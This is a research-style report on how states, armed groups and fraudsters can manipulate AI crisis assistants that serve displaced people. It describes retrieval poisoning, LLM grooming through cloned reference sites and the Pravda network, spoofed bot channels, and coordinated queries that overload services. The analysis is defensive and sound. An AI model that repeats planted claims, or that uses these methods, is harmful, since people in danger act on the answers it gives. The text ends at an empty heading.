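# How hostile states and criminals can manipulate AI information services during crises

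## What is an AI crisis information service, and where can it be attacked?

An AI crisis information service, or crisis assistant, is any AI service that people ask for practical information during a war, a disaster or displacement, such as which road is safe, where to find a bed tonight or how to register for aid. Some aid agencies and public bodies run their own assistants. Other people ask ChatGPT the same questions. The possible audience is very large, with nearly 118 million people living in forced displacement, according to a July 2026 statement by the International Rescue Committee (IRC, 2026), a refugee aid organisation.

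Armed groups, traffickers, fraudsters and hostile governments all have an interest in what these people believe. Someone who trusts a false answer may walk towards a checkpoint, pay a thief for a permit that does not exist, or stay away from a clinic. Misinformation is any false information, and disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. A crisis assistant can repeat either in a calm, well-written reply.

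The decisions at stake are often small and urgent. *The infrastructure of trust*, by CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people in crises, says that whether people move towards safety or danger, trust a vaccine advisory or register for aid depends on information. In an example the IRC gave the Associated Press, published in The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024), a woman from El Salvador who is crossing Mexico with her son asks a bot for shelter and services for the child, and it returns a list of providers near her. Language on the Move's *Digital mutual aid among migrants, in the shadow of ChatGPT* (2026), by Jenia Yudytska, a linguist who helps to run online groups for Ukrainian refugees in Austria, describes how recent arrivals trade advice on reaching family in occupied territory.

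Good information was scarce before AI arrived. Material on Malaysia and the Rohingya from ADSP, a platform on displacement in Asia, summarises a survey in which 68% of respondents relied on smugglers for information during the journey and only 5% had received everything they needed to know. Access to phones is also uneven. The Mixed Migration Centre's *Information and Technology* presents surveys from January 2021 to June 2026 in which 73% of respondents in Latin America had a smartphone, while 39% of those in Eastern and Southern Africa had no working phone. People without a working phone can still depend on a chatbot's answer when somebody else reads it to them.

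### Scripted bots, purpose-built assistants and general chatbots

A scripted bot shows a menu, and the user taps a button to receive text that staff wrote beforehand. *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), a report by The Engine Room for the international Red Cross federation (IFRC), drew on interviews with 11 practitioners and found that most humanitarian bots still worked roughly this way. The World Food Programme's Food Bot, for example, asked a fixed set of questions on Facebook Messenger and stored the replies for staff. Slightly more advanced bots react to keywords but fail easily when the wording changes. A bot that recognises "why?" may not recognise "how come?".

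Some agencies have deliberately kept their chatbots scripted. *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities*, by Pierluigi, de France and Weiss, gives two examples. Clara, the American Red Cross bot, runs on decision trees. For the SOLIS bot in Lebanon, the charity Solidarités International rejected generative AI in favour of messages that its own teams write and validate. Many SOLIS users said they preferred the bot to human staff on certain topics. A scripted bot can only send sentences that somebody at the agency approved, so a false web page can't affect its replies, although an impostor can still copy the bot.

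Purpose-built assistants give up some of that control in return for flexibility. An aid agency or public body runs the assistant on material it has chosen, but a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce likely wording, writes a new reply each time. Users can ask in their own words and often in their own language. GOV.UK Chat, which the UK's Government Digital Service describes in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), works this way, though it normally deals with public services, not emergencies.

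General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer crisis questions along with millions of others, and no aid agency picks their sources. *Language, migration, and ChatGPT*, a journal article, describes migrants using ChatGPT to deal with government procedures and medical consultations, with some errors. CDAC Network notes that a search engine shows several sources that a reader can compare, whereas a chatbot gives one synthesised answer, which can make a disputed matter look settled if it sounds confident.

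### Signpost and its AI pilots

The best-documented purpose-built assistant belongs to Signpost, an information service that the International Rescue Committee (IRC) and another charity, Mercy Corps, launched in 2015. For most of its history, Signpost used no generative AI. Local teams wrote articles, mapped nearby services and answered messages through web and social media channels. The IRC puts Signpost's reach since 2015 at more than 20 million people, both in an account of its AI work and in a July 2026 statement, which adds that the service has covered nearly 30 countries and more than 25 languages.

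AI accounts for very little of that reach. Signpost had already reached 18 million people by November 2024, when the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the IRC was looking to AI tools to extend its reach. In *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, the funder data.org credits the AI project it supported with serving 9,202 people.

The early pilots explain the caution. The IRC reports that the systems met its quality standards roughly 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, but that a person had to review each response before it could safely go out. If 9,202 people had each asked one question and nobody had reviewed the replies, a 75% success rate would have left about 2,300 of them with a substandard reply. Not all of those replies would have been false, because Signpost's quality framework also covers tone. Staff added that category, one of four, after noticing that chatbots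 ordered users about in an authoritative tone. The IRC does not break the failures down by type, so it is unclear how many responses were wrong and how many were only rude.

The IRC then built Signpost AI, a platform on which staff create agents for particular jobs, each with a defined role, a workflow and limits on the information it may use. Agents have been piloted in eight countries, mostly to support frontline staff and "in some contexts" to deal directly with users. Data.org instead lists six pilot countries for one tool, the Information Assistant (Kenya, Greece, Italy, El Salvador, Mexico and Libya), and 11 countries reached overall. The July 2026 statement describes new AI features that help human moderators respond by text and voice. It gives no newer quality score, so the latest is still the 75% from the early pilots, which is weak evidence of how the current agents perform.

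### One question, from the phone to the reply

Suppose a man in a town near a front line wants to know whether the road north is open. Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* follows an easier question, how to get a passport in Iraq, through an early version of the Signpost bot. The road question would take the same path.

1. Channel. The man finds a WhatsApp number on the service's website and writes to it. All he has to go on is a name, a picture and a number.

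2. Query. Software called a router sorts the message by intent. Signpost's version distinguished requests for contact details, requests for information about services, and requests for a human being. It also picked out search terms, here "road", "north" and "open".

3. Search. The software converts the terms into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents their meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of passages in the knowledge base, the collection of documents from which the system retrieves. Signpost's held almost 30,000 articles, along with its service maps. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two such lists: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles. The score reflects what a passage is about and has nothing to do with whether it is true. A notice that the road is open and a notice that it is closed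 may both match the question well.

4. Selected documents. The system copies out the closest passages. A true passage can still be the wrong one. Cole, in *Navigating Humanitarian AI*, reports on a prototype for asylum seekers in Turkey, built on more than 120 checked questions and answers. Asked what to do after a rejected asylum application, it returned correct advice for people in administrative detention, including a fifteen-day limit for appeals, although the question had not mentioned detention.

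5. Model. The software joins the passages, the question and a set of standing instructions into one text and sends it to a language model. Signpost had written 166 instructions, among them a rule to answer only from the knowledge base and otherwise explain the limits of what it held. The technical word for this is abstention: a system's decision not to answer, or to pass the question to a person. Cole found that instructions could encourage abstention but could not guarantee it, and that the prototype handled such cases correctly less often in Somali and Sorani Kurdish.

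6. Safety check. A second program compared the draft with 58 further rules and rewrote anything that broke them. The examples Signpost gives concern violence, self-harm, cultural respect and invented references. Rules like these can stop a reckless reply. They would probably pass a courteous, properly referenced reply that rests on a false road notice.

7. Reply. The man gets an answer with its sources listed underneath. A link is only a small part of provenance, the record of where a document came from, who approved it and when. For a road, "when" may be the most important part.

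8. Human referral. If the documents do not settle the matter, the question should go to somebody who can ring a colleague in the next town. In the version that the explainer describes, the option to speak to a human was still under construction.

The middle of this path uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and a language model then answers from them.

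### Training data and live retrieval

A false claim can enter an AI system's answer through either training or retrieval. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and patterns in that text shape everything the model later produces. Retrieval happens after the user asks a question, when the system fetches a document.

Yudytska gives an example of each from Austria. ChatGPT told a Ukrainian woman that the law obliged her to have health insurance, which Yudytska says is true in Germany but not in Austria. She attributes the error to training data with more material from Germany than from Austria. In another case, ChatGPT said that Ukrainians had to hand in their old refugee identity cards, and cited a page on the City of Vienna's website that said they did not have to. Retrieval had found the right page, but the generated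 summary had dropped the negation. Yudytska considers this second kind of error more misleading because it appears beside a link to an official source.

Nobody planted either mistake, but an attacker could use both routes. Text that enters through training has no effect until a developer collects data and trains a new model, after which it is hard to find and remove. Text that enters through retrieval can affect answers as soon as a search tool has indexed it, and stops doing so once someone removes it from the index. Retrieval is the route to worry about for a question about a road this afternoon, while training matters more for beliefs that change slowly, such as which organisations are trustworthy or who controls a region.

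A purpose-built assistant narrows the retrieval route to a library that its operator has chosen. The training route stays open, because the operator normally uses a ready-made model that retains everything it learned in training. The instruction to answer only from the knowledge base limits the model's use of that material, but Cole's results in Somali and Sorani Kurdish are a reason not to rely on the instruction too heavily.

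### The three entry points

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, from whom, where attacks can enter and which controls apply. In the road question example, outsiders can enter through the sources, the channel and the queries. More ordinary break-ins tend to lead to the same places. For example, a thief with a staff password would most likely use it to alter a document or take over an account.

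An AI system draws on sources when it searches and, before that, when it is trained. A poisoned source is a document or site that somebody has planted or altered so that an AI system will repeat a false claim. LLM grooming means publishing large amounts of material online so that language models learn or retrieve it. Both techniques work best in a data void, a subject with so little reliable material that planted material dominates search results. General chatbots that search the open web are more exposed than purpose-built assistants, and researchers have measured how data voids affect their answers. To poison a purpose-built assistant, an attacker has to get a document into the operator's chosen library or tamper with a site the operator copies from. The Turkish prototype, for instance, automatically extracted its material from a public website that Cole's organisation ran with a Turkish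 partner. This was efficient, but it would also have copied any unauthorised change to the site.

Information voids exist even in peaceful places. To move to a longer-term permit in Austria, a refugee must have housing "according to local standards", but Yudytska searched legal databases and asked lawyers and could not find out what those standards are. War creates such gaps within hours, as in CDAC Network's example of a road that is safe in the morning and unsafe by the afternoon. Meanwhile, the people who would normally correct the record go quiet as the town hall closes, the mast loses power and the local reporter leaves. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, observes that in emergencies public sentiment often hardens before officials have drafted a statement. The available documents may then include an honest notice from yesterday and a false one from ten minutes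 ago, and a system that favours recent documents will pick the false one.

The channel is where the user sends a question and receives the reply. A spoofed channel is an account, bot, site, app or message that an impostor passes off as a trusted service's own. The victim's question never reaches the real service, so the impostor does not have to defeat its search, model or 58 safety rules, and a carefully built knowledge base does not help.

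Poor internet connections make impersonation easier. When the official site won't load, people try whichever account a neighbour forwards, and they share answers as screenshots, which don't link back to the source. Yudytska's volunteers already spend time disputing ChatGPT screenshots whose neat formatting and legal citations look official whether or not the content is right, and a forged screenshot of an aid agency's bot would look just as official.

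An operator cannot close off queries as an entry point for attacks, because a crisis assistant exists to take questions from strangers. Coordinated queries are many requests sent under one plan to probe, overload or mislead a service. Attackers probe by looking for questions that produce a mistake they can use. They can overload a service by using up its computing budget, which in this field is often tiny. Cole's whole project ran on 2,000 dollars of donated cloud credit, and Cole warns that outsiders can hijack a chatbot for unrelated tasks at its owner's expense. Attackers can also overload the staff. If a moderator has to approve every reply, a few thousand fake questions will delay answers to the real ones.

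Even a system that writes no answers can be manipulated with fake enquiries. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, uses AI in its *CareLine* to spot duplicates among the thousands of emails that refugees in Asia and the Pacific send each month, and to sort and route the rest to staff, who make the decisions. Fake enquiries could push genuine ones down the queue or suggest a need that does not exist. A flood of them would be hard to detect in a crisis, because genuine demand also jumps and frightened people in one town ask nearly identical questions within minutes of each other, which is also what an attack would look like. In Libya in 2020, for example, the World Food Programme and its partners set up an emergency chatbot because a call centre was getting too many calls.

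The man asking about the road would struggle to notice any of this. He may not read the language of the official notice, and the quickest way to check for himself is to drive north, which he is trying to avoid. Before chatbots existed, aid agencies partly addressed this problem through rumour tracking, which means collecting unverified claims from a community, checking them and returning answers to it. This is slower than a chatbot, which replies in seconds, because somebody has to reach a person who has seen the road.

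## Who spreads false information to displaced people, and what harm has it done?

Nearly all the documented cases involve Facebook, Telegram, text messages or video. Attackers have used these for years, while AI crisis assistants are new and still reach few people. The cases still matter for AI services because the same attackers would have the same motives, and a chatbot that searches the open web may find the same posts.

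To show that false information physically hurt someone, investigators need evidence that the claim was false, that people acted on it, and that they came to harm as a result. They can often show that the claim was false. Proving that it led to the harm is difficult in a war, where people who didn't believe it are dying too. IFRC's *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes direct from indirect harm by how clearly a specific incident explains the damage.

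### Armed groups

Armed groups use false information to move civilians or to keep them where they are. In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which have been fighting each other since April 2023, both do this. *Information Manipulation in Sudan*, published by the Thomson Foundation, a charity that supports journalism, describes how the RSF floods a town with threats before an assault so that residents leave. Their departure leaves fewer people to help the defenders or witness the assault.

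ACAPS (2025), a group that analyses humanitarian crises, reviewed more than 40 public sources on digital harm in Sudan and found that false claims about which areas were safe had led civilians to delay leaving, return to contested areas or walk into renewed fighting. In El Fasher and the nearby Zamzam camp, civilians died trying to flee after receiving misleading information about safe routes supposedly opened by an RSF-aligned militia. ACAPS took this finding from CDAC Network's research, so the two organisations are not independent sources for it. CDAC Network's *Sudan's information war* also concludes that false narratives led directly to civilian deaths.

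On 31 July 2025, two leaders of an RSF-led alliance appealed to residents of El Fasher, then under siege, to leave immediately for an area called Qarni, according to Darfur 24. One of them, Al-Hadi Idris, the RSF-appointed governor of Darfur, said in a video address that forces at Qarni would ensure people's safety. Two days later, RSF fighters killed at least 14 civilians there, according to a Sudanese rights group cited in AFP's *Sudan paramilitaries kill 14 civilians fleeing besieged city*. AFP could not verify the toll because of a communications blackout. In Sudan Tribune's *RSF kills at least 15 civilians fleeing El Fasher* (2025), local sources said the dead had been leaving in response to the appeals.

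This is about as close as the record comes to proven physical harm, although it is not clear that anybody intended it. Idris may have helped to set a trap, or he may have promised safety he had no power to enforce. In either case, a crisis assistant that favours official statements could have repeated the appeal with an accurate reference, because it came from named officials who claimed to govern the area.

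A report on the RSF's final offensive against El Fasher, covered by allAfrica, estimates that more than 1,600 people died along the exit routes within days. False directions should not be blamed for every one of these deaths, because people had every reason to flee without being told to.

False good news can keep people from fleeing in time. Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan's digital war* (2026) describes how a woman named Suha stayed at home in Wad Madani with her three brothers in December 2023 because pro-army platforms were celebrating a decisive victory. By the next morning the army had withdrawn and the city had fallen. The four fled on foot, and army intelligence officers detained them at a checkpoint on suspicion of helping the rebels.

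The same article describes Musab al-Sayyid, who fled southern Khartoum with his diabetic mother after a Facebook page warned that attackers would wipe out the neighbourhood within hours. Robbers took her medicine on the way, and she died. The link between the post and her death is weaker than the headline suggests, because Sudan Tribune calls the page unverified but does not show that the warning was false, and heavy fighting was already under way nearby.

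Armed groups can also cut off the phone and internet access people need to check claims. ACAPS reports that both sides have attacked digital infrastructure, and that a month-long blackout in February 2024 left 30 million people without phone or internet access. CDAC Network found that aid agencies also leave gaps in information, because they often avoid politically sensitive subjects for fear of seeming partial. Hostile groups then fill those gaps.

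### False accusations against aid workers

Displaced people may ask an AI assistant whether a kitchen, clinic or charity is safe, and anyone trying to mislead them has an interest in influencing the answer. According to CDAC Network's *Strengthening Sudan's humanitarian information environment with AI*, Facebook users claimed in 2024 that volunteers at a communal kitchen in Khartoum were feeding soldiers from one of the warring sides, and attackers killed the volunteers within hours. The paper introduces a pilot with the company Valent to detect such campaigns.

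The Thomson Foundation reports that a suicide drone hit a kitchen in the Shambat area less than 48 hours after an army officer claimed on Facebook that its staff were collaborating with the RSF. This may be the same attack, but the timings differ and the foundation gives no death toll, so it is unclear whether there were one or two.

In both accounts, the people accused were also the people attacked, which is much stronger evidence than a general rise in hostility. It still doesn't establish whether the posts caused the attacks, because if the army had already chosen the kitchen as a target, the officer's post could have been an excuse prepared in advance. The same problem affects the Thomson Foundation's broader claim of a "clear causal chain" from online campaigns to massacres. In El Geneina, false claims that young men from the Masalit ethnic group were carrying weapons came before massacres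 with more than 2,000 confirmed deaths. But if the same force planned both the propaganda and the assault, the false claims would have come first whether or not they contributed to the killings.

No attacker has been identified in a recent case from Libya. UNHCR's July briefing *Hate speech and misinformation are creating real-world harm for displaced people* (2026) describes online calls to share the GPS coordinates of staff addresses, videos that called Libyan staff traitors, and deepfakes (AI-made video or audio that imitates a real person) of the agency's representative in the country. UNHCR says the campaign incited abuse of refugees and affected the safety of its staff, and that such campaigns can keep refugees from registering or collecting aid. It also mentions death as a possible consequence, but does not describe a particular killing or injury.

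During protests in Kenya in 2024, an influencer falsely claimed in a tweet that Kenya Red Cross vehicles were carrying politicians, the IFRC reports. People then attacked the vehicles and disrupted first aid. The account comes from the Kenya Red Cross itself and does not mention injuries, but the attackers targeted what the influencer had named, which suggests that the tweet prompted the attack.

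Corrections may not undo the damage. After wildfires forced everyone out of Jasper, Canada, in 2024, a coordinated campaign falsely claimed that the Canadian Red Cross was absent and that donations would not reach residents. The organisation rebutted these claims as they spread. Its later survey of the area found that trust in the Red Cross had risen but that belief in the campaign's main claims was still significant, though the IFRC gives no percentages.

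UNHCR's briefing also reports that 93% of staff who answered a survey had witnessed misinformation, disinformation or hate speech that affected the agency's work. It does not give the number of respondents, the response rate or the wording of the question. Staff who had seen abuse may have been more likely to reply, and the figure counts an honest mistake about opening hours the same as a threat of violence. An earlier survey in UNHCR's *Lessons from operations*, which drew 450 replies, found that 20% of respondents had themselves been targeted because of their jobs and 37% saw misinformation or disinformation affecting UNHCR's mandate every month. These surveys are good evidence that staff encounter the problem often, but they do not measure how many refugees it has hurt.

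### Hostile states

Russia's war in Ukraine is the best-documented case of a state aiming false information at people who are deciding whether to flee. *When Words Become Weapons* (2023), a report by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, examined about 6,300 messages from known pro-Russian Telegram channels. Around 5,400 included material about evacuations. These messages were not necessarily false, but some misrepresented when and where organised evacuations would take place, or whether they existed at all. Others falsely claimed that Ukrainian troops were blocking the routes or attacking people who used them, which would encourage residents to stay.

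In Kharkiv, by contrast, fake alerts told people to leave. Reuters reported that some residents received them in early April 2024, with the logo of Ukraine's emergency service and a graphic of supposedly safe routes. The alerts told residents to go by 22 April, before Russian forces surrounded the city. A fake map on Facebook bore the state emblem, showed invented road closures and predicted missile strikes in particular areas. The regional police chief received about ten such messages in the weeks before Russia attacked the region on 10 May. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia, whose foreign ministry and security service did not respond to Reuters. In late April a Russian airstrike also put the city's main television tower out of action, leaving residents with one fewer way to check what they were told.

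Hardly anybody left the city, whose population the mayor put at 1.3 million in late May, roughly the same as before the offensive. By contrast, several officials and experts thought disinformation had contributed to the panic in 2022, when hundreds of thousands fled, although the approaching army was surely reason enough for many. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation counted twice as many false messages aimed at the city in 2024 as in March 2022, but by then residents had become more suspicious and more used to danger. Counting messages is therefore a poor way to estimate harm. Counting the documents planted to mislead an AI service would be just as poor, because a planted document has no effect unless the service retrieves it to answer someone's question.

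Once a state controls territory, its aim shifts from moving people to making the occupation seem accepted. Pro-Russian networks fill websites that chatbots may search, and they also post where local people talk. DFRLab's *Digital occupation*, a joint investigation with the research group OpenMinds, identified 3,634 automated Telegram accounts active between January 2024 and April 2025. They left 316,790 comments in channels associated with occupied parts of Ukraine, often responding to local events such as power or water cuts. Only about a third of the comments were unique. DFRLab says language models often help turn one message into hundreds of variations, and it found odd phrasing that suggested AI had written many of these.

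The investigators did not measure whether the comments changed anyone's mind, and they attributed no injuries to the network. A crisis assistant could mistake the comments for local knowledge. For example, when summarising what residents say about the water supply, it could treat fifty reworded comments as reports from fifty residents.

False requests can endanger the people who answer them. In January 2026, Yevhen Tkachov of the aid mission Proliska told Espreso TV (2026) that Russians had repeatedly tried to lure evacuation volunteers in Donetsk region with fake calls for help. Volunteers check requests with police, local activists and military administrations before setting out. Tkachov's account is one organisation's testimony and includes no count of cases or casualties. It is also the closest example here to an attack through queries, because a false request reaches an aid service in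 the same way as a real one.

### The armband channel

Some attackers want only to hurt people they hate. In the first days of Russia's 2022 invasion, African nationals in Ukraine heard little from their own governments and organised their escape in Telegram and WhatsApp groups. Members shared information about border queues and alternative routes, and raised money for transport. DFRLab's *Fake Telegram group urges Africans in Ukraine to wear armbands*, published on 2 March 2022, found that suspected white supremacists had set up at least one channel posing as another such group.

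The channel told Nigerians to wear red or yellow armbands so that soldiers would recognise them as foreigners. Russian soldiers were wearing red and Ukraine's civil defence forces yellow, so anyone who followed the advice would have looked like a combatant. A pinned post told members to put on red armbands and head for Odesa, from where they could supposedly escape to Turkey. Ukraine never lost Odesa, although DFRLab describes it as Russian-held. The post would therefore have sent civilians towards Ukrainian defenders wearing the same colour as Russian soldiers.

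DFRLab reported no injuries and did not establish that anybody followed the advice, so the harm is plausible but unproven. The case is still relevant to AI because the advice is polite and practical, the kind that safety rules don't block. A reader would have to know what the colours meant that week to see that following it might get someone shot.

### Traffickers and smugglers

Smugglers sell passage across borders, while traffickers recruit or move people, usually by force or deception, to exploit them. Both can profit from the same lies. UNHCR warns that smugglers and traffickers use digital platforms to make false promises of safety, legal routes and jobs, which lead people into dangerous and exploitative situations. Its briefing supports the claim that this happens, but it documents no specific case and names no victim, platform or date.

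This mechanism is plausible because many Rohingya in the survey mentioned earlier depended on smugglers for information during the journey. Attacks on an aid agency's reputation can make things worse, since people who no longer believe the agency still need to find a way out. UNHCR observes in *Lessons from operations* that rumours that undermine trust in aid organisations can make displaced people more vulnerable to traffickers.

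In Sudan, a spokesman for displaced people from Zamzam camp, Mohammed Khamis Doudah, accused the RSF-led alliance of luring people out of El Fasher to capture them for ransom, Sudan Tribune reported. The report covered by allAfrica found that the RSF and allied militias did abduct people for ransom during the final offensive, but Doudah's accusation is the only evidence that people were lured out.

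### Fraudsters and people paid by the click

Ordinary fraudsters want money, or personal data they can turn into money. Some sell resettlement places under UNHCR's name. In a 2024 UNHCR survey in Poland, 20% of respondents had encountered fraud or intentional misinformation aimed at refugees and migrants. UNHCR does not separate the two or say how many people lost anything, so the figure measures only exposure.

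Some people also profit from crises without taking money from the victims. ACAPS describes an investigation by the Sudanese outlet Beam Reports into a network of more than 50 Facebook pages, run from Indonesia, that recycled hate speech and war propaganda from TikTok for Sudanese audiences. No government or armed group was paying for it. The operators earned money from subscriptions and from virtual gifts that viewers buy on the platforms. A community member in China told the IFRC that people who had never visited a disaster site used AI and old earthquake photographs to make fake images, because views bring in money.

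These operators may not care what anybody believes, which makes them hard to predict. A defender who looks only for political motives would miss an operator who invents a flood warning to get clicks.

False alarms also help thieves. Sudan Tribune reports that in one night in mid-May 2023 more than 15,000 people fled parts of Khartoum North and Omdurman after coordinated rumours of an attack. There was no military threat, and looters systematically emptied the houses. The article gives no source for the figure and does not identify who started the rumours, so the looters may have started them or may only have taken advantage of the empty streets.

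### Has anybody attacked a humanitarian AI assistant?

These investigations did not set out to find deliberate attacks on purpose-built humanitarian AI assistants, and none reports a confirmed one. There are also several reasons to expect that any such attacks would go unreported.

Until recently, AI information services gave attackers little to target. The IRC's early pilots, for example, were small, and staff reviewed each response. Facebook would have been more effective for an attacker trying to make people flee a town. The lack of attacks on small, supervised pilots is weak evidence of what will happen to larger services that answer without review.

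False answers from a chatbot are harder to detect than false Facebook posts, which are public and which researchers can find months later. A chatbot's reply may go to only one person. ACAPS warns that its own study may have missed many hidden harms because it relied on public information. Harm from private chatbot conversations would be even harder to find that way. The person who received the false answer may never learn that it was false, or may be unable to complain.

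Even an operator who sees a bad reply may not recognise it as an attack. The IRC's early pilots produced many substandard responses with no attacker involved, so a wrong answer about a road would look like an ordinary mistake unless somebody traced it to its source document and asked who had put that document there. Operators may also prefer not to publicise what they find, since the news could frighten users and donors.

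A lack of reports is informative only if an attack would probably have become public. If an attack had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 90% chance of no reports after an attack, compared with 100% if there had been no attack. The lack of reports should therefore reduce the odds of a past attack by only a tenth. The one in ten figure is illustrative, as nobody has measured the real one.

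The closest known case involves official warning apps, which give urgent advice that people trust but do not use a chatbot. On the evening of 1 November 2026, hackers sent false warnings of air raids, radiation and chemical threats through Ukraine's air-alert app, which more than 6.6 million people rely on. *In the Russia-Ukraine war, nothing Is sacred* (Averre, 2026) reports 122 false alert events in seven minutes. Hours later, users of the Russian emergency ministry's app received warnings of incoming nuclear warheads, and some were told to shelter in basements. Authorities in both countries confirmed the hacks, according to *Fake warnings of nuclear attack* (Lister, Vlasova and Chernova, 2026), but it was unclear who was responsible or whether the hacks were linked.

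A crisis assistant would have been vulnerable to the Ukrainian hack even if nobody had tampered with it. Several independent warning services automatically copied the official data and passed on the false alerts. In the Lviv region, some outdoor loudspeakers announced a nonexistent radiation danger.

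## Can hostile states plant answers in chatbots by filling the web?

A government can try to make chatbots repeat a false claim, without hacking anything, by filling the web with it. This is called LLM grooming. There is good evidence that states are doing this, but patchier evidence that it works. Mainstream chatbots usually reject false claims about events that many reliable outlets have covered, but one planted page can be enough to make them repeat a false claim about a subject that no reliable outlet has covered.

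### The Social Design Agency files

The clearest evidence of intent is a set of leaked files linked to the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions for spreading disinformation on the Kremlin's behalf. The news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained the files and shared them with other newsrooms. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes one document, "Projects 2026", which lists eight influence projects, some already under way. Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 files, dated May 2023 to April 2026, for the Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*.

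Several of the plans involve imitation reference sites. A proposal from April 2026, eight weeks before Armenia's election, was to clone Wikipedia, see which pages attracted the most readers and insert pro-Russian material into them. According to a planning document dated 15 January, a similar German project had already created 200,000 pages. Its monthly targets included editing 100 articles and using them to "train" six AI platforms.

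At 100 edits a month, SDA staff would alter 1,200 pages in a year, or 0.6% of the German site. If that site is a copy of Wikipedia, as the Armenian one was meant to be, the rest would be ordinary articles. Someone who read ten random pages at the end of the year would have a 94% chance of seeing no altered pages. An aid worker choosing sources for a knowledge base might well check no more than that.

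It is unclear what the planners meant by "training", since outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT. *Projects 2026*, the English translation published on Khodorkovsky's blog, gives the target as six platforms and "500 per month", but what the 500 are is not stated. Staff may have intended to give chatbots the articles in conversation, which would probably have little effect on other people's answers. They may also have meant to publish pages where AI companies' software would collect them. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that the method is to reach chatbots indirectly by flooding search engines with pages that refer to one another.

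The files are probably genuine. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were real because their content and style resemble SDA documents disclosed in 2024. A forger could have imitated both, but Bloomberg also found evidence that is harder to fake. Its reporters used historical records of the Domain Name System, which show where a web address pointed in the past, to confirm that 42 sites shown in the leaked screenshots had existed. Almost all were hosted at a single Russian internet address, which also appears in the files. The reporters also found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, created in January, which their hosting company has since suspended. Most of the files carry no SDA logo, however, and Laine and colleagues warn that many have no clear author, so some may have originated in Russia's presidential administration.

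None of this shows that any chatbot's answers changed. The targets in "Projects 2026" count articles, images and posts, and the progress figures come from a contractor with an incentive to exaggerate its activity. Armenia offers a partial check on what such work achieves. DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) compares the months before the election with a period in 2025. Pro-Russian outlets published about 16% more, but mainstream Armenian media cited Russian-origin content about half as often, down from 44 to 23 mentions per 1,000 articles. The prime minister, whom the campaign had targeted, won decisively. DFRLab measured news coverage, not chatbot answers, so the planted material could still have influenced chatbots more than it influenced editors.

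### Websites with hardly any readers

The largest known operation of this kind is the Pravda network. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, identifying more than 190 coordinated sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filtered the network out of their training data. The paper also repeats an estimate that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly 10,000 a day. The operators write very little themselves. According to DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, they republish material from sanctioned Russian news outlets and Telegram channels, and began building sites for particular countries in the summer of 2023.

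Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. This low readership is the main reason researchers suspect that the intended audience is software. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people in Moscow were discussing the method, but it is weaker evidence of what Pravda's operators intended.

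Some of the network's output has reached the archives from which developers take training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. It held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share, since each monthly release contains about two billion pages. Developers also filter the archive before they train on it.

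DFRLab tested what survives the filtering by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. Meta had released this model without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. It completed, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Common Crawl had saved several pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, without their text because it only loads in a browser.

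Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the experiment could not show whether any model has absorbed them. A chatbot that can recite the RT article might also still answer, correctly, that the laboratories are a Russian invention. There is no evidence yet that Pravda has changed a model through its training data.

Openly published state media may matter more than covert networks. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) draws on 118 million state media articles from archives that developers use for training. State media made up only 0.19% of pages in the English archive in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 6.5% of Amharic and 5.9% of Pashto. These figures include public broadcasters with editorial independence. In English, outlets under government control supplied 93% of the state media pages by 2025, up from 39%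 in 2013. One reason for the recent jump is that independent publishers have blocked the software that collects pages for AI companies. Their reasons are understandable, but blocking leaves less independent reporting in the archives to offset the propaganda.

Others besides Russia publish for chatbots. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which Piro, an American advertising firm, runs with Israeli funding. The institute published more than 100 articles in its first month. Each headline is a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether there is a policy of starvation in Gaza. Gault's outlet, 404 Media, ran three of the articles through an AI detection tool, which classified them as entirely machine-written apart from their bibliographies. The site also has a file that makes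 its pages easier for language models to read, and Piro sells companies a service for shaping what chatbots tell customers.

Unlike the SDA's clones, the institute discloses Piro's role at the foot of every page, and Piro files reports on a public register at the US Justice Department. Visitors to the site can therefore find out who is behind it, but someone who reads a chatbot's summary of the article may never see the footer.

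### Why audits of chatbots disagree

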